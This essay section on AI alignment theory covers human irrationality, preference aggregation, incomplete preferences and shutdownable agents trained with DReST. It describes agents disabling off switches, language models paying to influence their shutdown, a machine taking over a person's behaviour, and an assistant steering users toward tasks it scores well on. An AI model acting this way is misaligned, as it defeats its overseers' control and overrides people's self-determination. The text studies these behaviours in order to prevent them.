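Designers usually assume that people choose better options more often and make mistakes at random, as in the off-switch game. But many human errors are systematic. One remedy is to list the known biases, but researchers may have missed some. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer *resource rationality*, which explains mistakes as sensible uses of limited time and computing power. Acting from habit, for instance, saves the effort of planning. A machine with this model would give more weight to decisions people had thought about longer, and it would have a reason to reject the idea that Alice always picks the worst option.

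Armstrong and Mindermann are less hopeful. They think explaining all human biases this way would be extremely difficult and would mean wrongly assuming that people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's. The second criticism applies to explanations that treat biases as optimal for our ancestors, but is less damaging to a model based only on the assumption that thinking takes effort. Even so, behaviour alone can't show that this assumption about people is correct.

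A machine could also look at how someone makes a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has a strong poker hand and stays in, even though Bob is betting as though his is stronger. She may want to win money and expect her cards to win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and take his confidence as a sign that he will win. Her reasoning would show which explanation is right, but to read it from her brain, a machine would first have to know which activity represented the cards and which represented Bob.

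Even a machine with a correct model of human error could end up controlling people. Suppose Alice's own choices give her 0.5 of the best possible reward, and a machine could raise this to 0.9 by taking control of her behaviour. If her reward function doesn't include self-determination, the machine should take control in order to maximize her reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this the darker side of the argument that robots shouldn't always obey irrational people.

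### Combining several people's preferences

So far the machine has had only one person to please. Russell lists decisions that affect several people as another open problem. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that seems to offer an answer. It assumes that:

- every person has preferences that a utility function can represent;
- the machine does too;
- everyone agrees about the probabilities;
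- if everyone prefers one prospect to another, so does the machine.

The machine's utility function must then be a weighted sum of everyone else's:

$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x)$$

The weights can't depend on the outcome $x$. Harsanyi also argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would be should consider each equally likely.

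But equal weights mean little without a common scale. Suppose a town can build a park or a library:

| | Ann | Ben | Sum | Sum if we multiply Ben's numbers by ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | 10 | 2 | 12 | 30 |
| Library | 4 | 6 | 10 | 64 |

The choice changes from the park to the library even though Ben's preferences are the same in both versions. This resembles the earlier problem of comparing scales across hypotheses, but a reliable answer can't remove this one because Ann and Ben both exist. A machine with complete information about their preferences would still have to compare their scales.

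Developers may combine people's preferences without noticing. When they use RLHF, they usually train one reward model on many people's judgments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2024 result that this is equivalent to the *Borda count*, a voting rule that gives each option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A gets an average of 1.2 points and B gets 1.4, so B wins, although most people prefer A. If we remove C, which nobody ranks first, A wins.

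Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that the preferences designers collect may not be the ones that matter. Most users might say they would enjoy a chatbot that could reproduce copyrighted stories, but copyright holders may deserve a veto. The researchers recommend having many AI systems, each following norms that the people it affects could accept, instead of one system that maximizes the sum of everyone's utilities. This avoids adding up utilities, but people still have to negotiate the norms, and some will have more bargaining power than others.

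### Must a rational machine maximize expected utility?

The machine's own preferences raise a separate question. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies to any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

- *Completeness*: the agent can rank any two prospects, or regards them as equally good.
- *Transitivity*: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- *Continuity*: small changes in probability don't cause sudden jumps in its preferences.
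- *Independence*: its preference between A and B stays the same if we mix both with the same chance of C.

People often defend these conditions with *money pumps*, which are series of trades that leave an agent worse off. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for each improvement. If it starts with A, it will pay to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. It then has A again but has spent $3.

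Completeness is harder to defend. Suppose someone can't rank staying in their country on a salary of 30,000 against leaving, or leaving against staying on 29,000. They might give up staying on 30,000 for leaving, then give up leaving for staying on 29,000, and end up 1,000 worse off. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson uses this kind of case to argue for completeness. Elliott Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by never accepting an option worse than one it has already turned down, so it would refuse the 29,000 after giving up the 30,000. Another philosopher, Petersen, has formalized such a rule and argues that it protects agents with incomplete preferences from money pumps.

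The rule makes an agent's choices depend on options that are no longer available, which Gustafsson considers irrational. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think Thornley's reply is a reason to doubt Gustafsson's principle. A machine following the rule would also have to remember the options it had turned down, and it could still lose money if it lost its memory between trades.

Other critics say the theorem reveals little about real machines. Many utility functions would take too much computation to maximize exactly. And almost any behaviour maximizes some utility function. An agent that does nothing, for example, maximizes a function that gives 1 to doing nothing and 0 to everything else.

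These criticisms show that a capable machine doesn't have to maximize expected utility, so designers who want a machine with incomplete preferences need not assume that it would be irrational. Training for a high score may still produce behaviour that resembles maximization, however, so the criticisms don't establish that developers will build something else.

### Agents that don't rank shorter futures against longer ones

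Thornley uses incomplete preferences to address the shutdown problem. His agent has *preferences only between same-length trajectories* (POST), where a trajectory is everything that happens until the agent shuts down. It prefers ten deliveries to nine if it shuts down in the evening, and four to three if it shuts down at noon. It has no preference between shutting down at noon and carrying on until evening.

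As in the choice between two countries, having no preference is different from regarding the options as equally good. An agent that regarded them as equally good would start to resist a noon shutdown once it could make eleven deliveries by evening, while a POST agent would still have no preference.

The chess program from the first section shows how this could work. Suppose disabling the off switch takes a little thinking time, so that the program's chance of winning a completed game falls from 90% to 89%. An expected utility maximizer disables the switch, because doing so raises its overall chance of winning from 72% to 89%. A POST agent compares games of the same length. Disabling the switch lowers its chance of winning a completed game, and it can't win an interrupted game anyway, so it gains nothing by disabling the switch. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024) claims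 only that POST will "plausibly" keep agents from spending resources to resist shutdown, since this requires a further assumption about how they deal with uncertainty.

The training method is called *Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories* (DReST). The agent plays a series of short episodes and earns less each time it repeats a length. Suppose there are two episodes, a perfect performance earns 1, and repeating a length halves the reward. Always choosing the same length earns 1.5. Choosing between two lengths by coin toss earns 1.75 on average, because half the time the lengths differ and the total is 2. The agent can't tell which episode it is in, so it can't deliberately alternate. It does best by choosing the length at random and then performing as well as possible.

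*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) describes training simple agents to move around grids this way. The agents learned to pursue their goals effectively at each length and to choose randomly between lengths. The paper, which was published in a journal in 2025, presents these results as initial evidence that the method could work for advanced agents.

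Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the tests to larger neural networks and two language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave the language models an unfamiliar kind of task in which they could pay to influence when shutdown happened. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives these results:

| | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
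|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Share of prompts where this was the likeliest choice | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.00 |

The first row matters more for safety than the second, which looks like near-complete success. A truly neutral agent wouldn't pay at all, so a 23% or 30% chance of paying is still high. But the training carried over to a new kind of task and didn't make the agents less useful. In the tests with larger networks, DReST agents were 11% or 18% more useful than agents with an ordinary reward, depending on the learning algorithm.

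POST abandons completeness, so no utility function can represent the agent's preferences. Russell's machine keeps completeness because every hypothesis assigns a number to every outcome, and so does their average. A POST agent's reason to accept shutdown doesn't depend on having something to learn, as the reason for Russell's machine does. But a POST agent can still maximize a harmful goal until someone switches it off, and it has no reason to spend resources repairing a broken off switch.

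Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extending the idea to general assistants. If an assistant scores 9 on maths problems and 5 on essays, it gains by persuading its user to ask for maths. A designer could remove that incentive by giving the assistant preferences about how well it does each sequence of tasks, but no preferences between different sequences. They admit that nobody knows how to do this at scale.

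The two approaches can also work together. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* treats shutdown as part of an assistance game, where each option combines a task with a decision to shut down or stay on. The person tells the machine both what they prefer and whether they want it to shut down. One condition makes preferences about tasks independent of preferences about shutdown, so a more attractive task can't become a reason to stay on.

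### The same problems for limits on optimization

Satisficers, quantilizers and agents with impact penalties also need a goal, so their designers face many of the same questions about human values. These kinds of agent differ in how precise the answers have to be.

A satisficer with a separate threshold for each value doesn't need an exchange rate between them. It could require at least 5 for both freedom and security. But neither staying (9, 2) nor leaving (2, 9) would pass, so separate thresholds don't settle the hardest choices. Somebody also has to decide whose values get a threshold and how high to set it.

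A quantilizer can imitate people without working out which of their actions are mistakes, but it may copy those mistakes. Its limit on expected harm applies to every possible cost function. With $q = 0.1$, the expected harm to Ann or to Ben is at most ten times what it would be under the base distribution, whether we measure it by their old values or their new ones. This doesn't require comparing Ann's harm with Ben's. But the quantilizer still needs a utility function to rank its actions, and that function may have to combine their preferences.

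The weight of an impact penalty determines how much the task counts relative to everything else, and the measure of impact determines how much a change to Ann's life counts relative to a change to Ben's. The penalty discourages an agent from changing what people want only if the measure includes those changes.

None of these limits requires a designer to give up completeness. A quantilizer, for example, ranks all its options but doesn't always pick the best, whereas a POST agent tries to do as well as possible at each length but has no ranking that covers all lengths.
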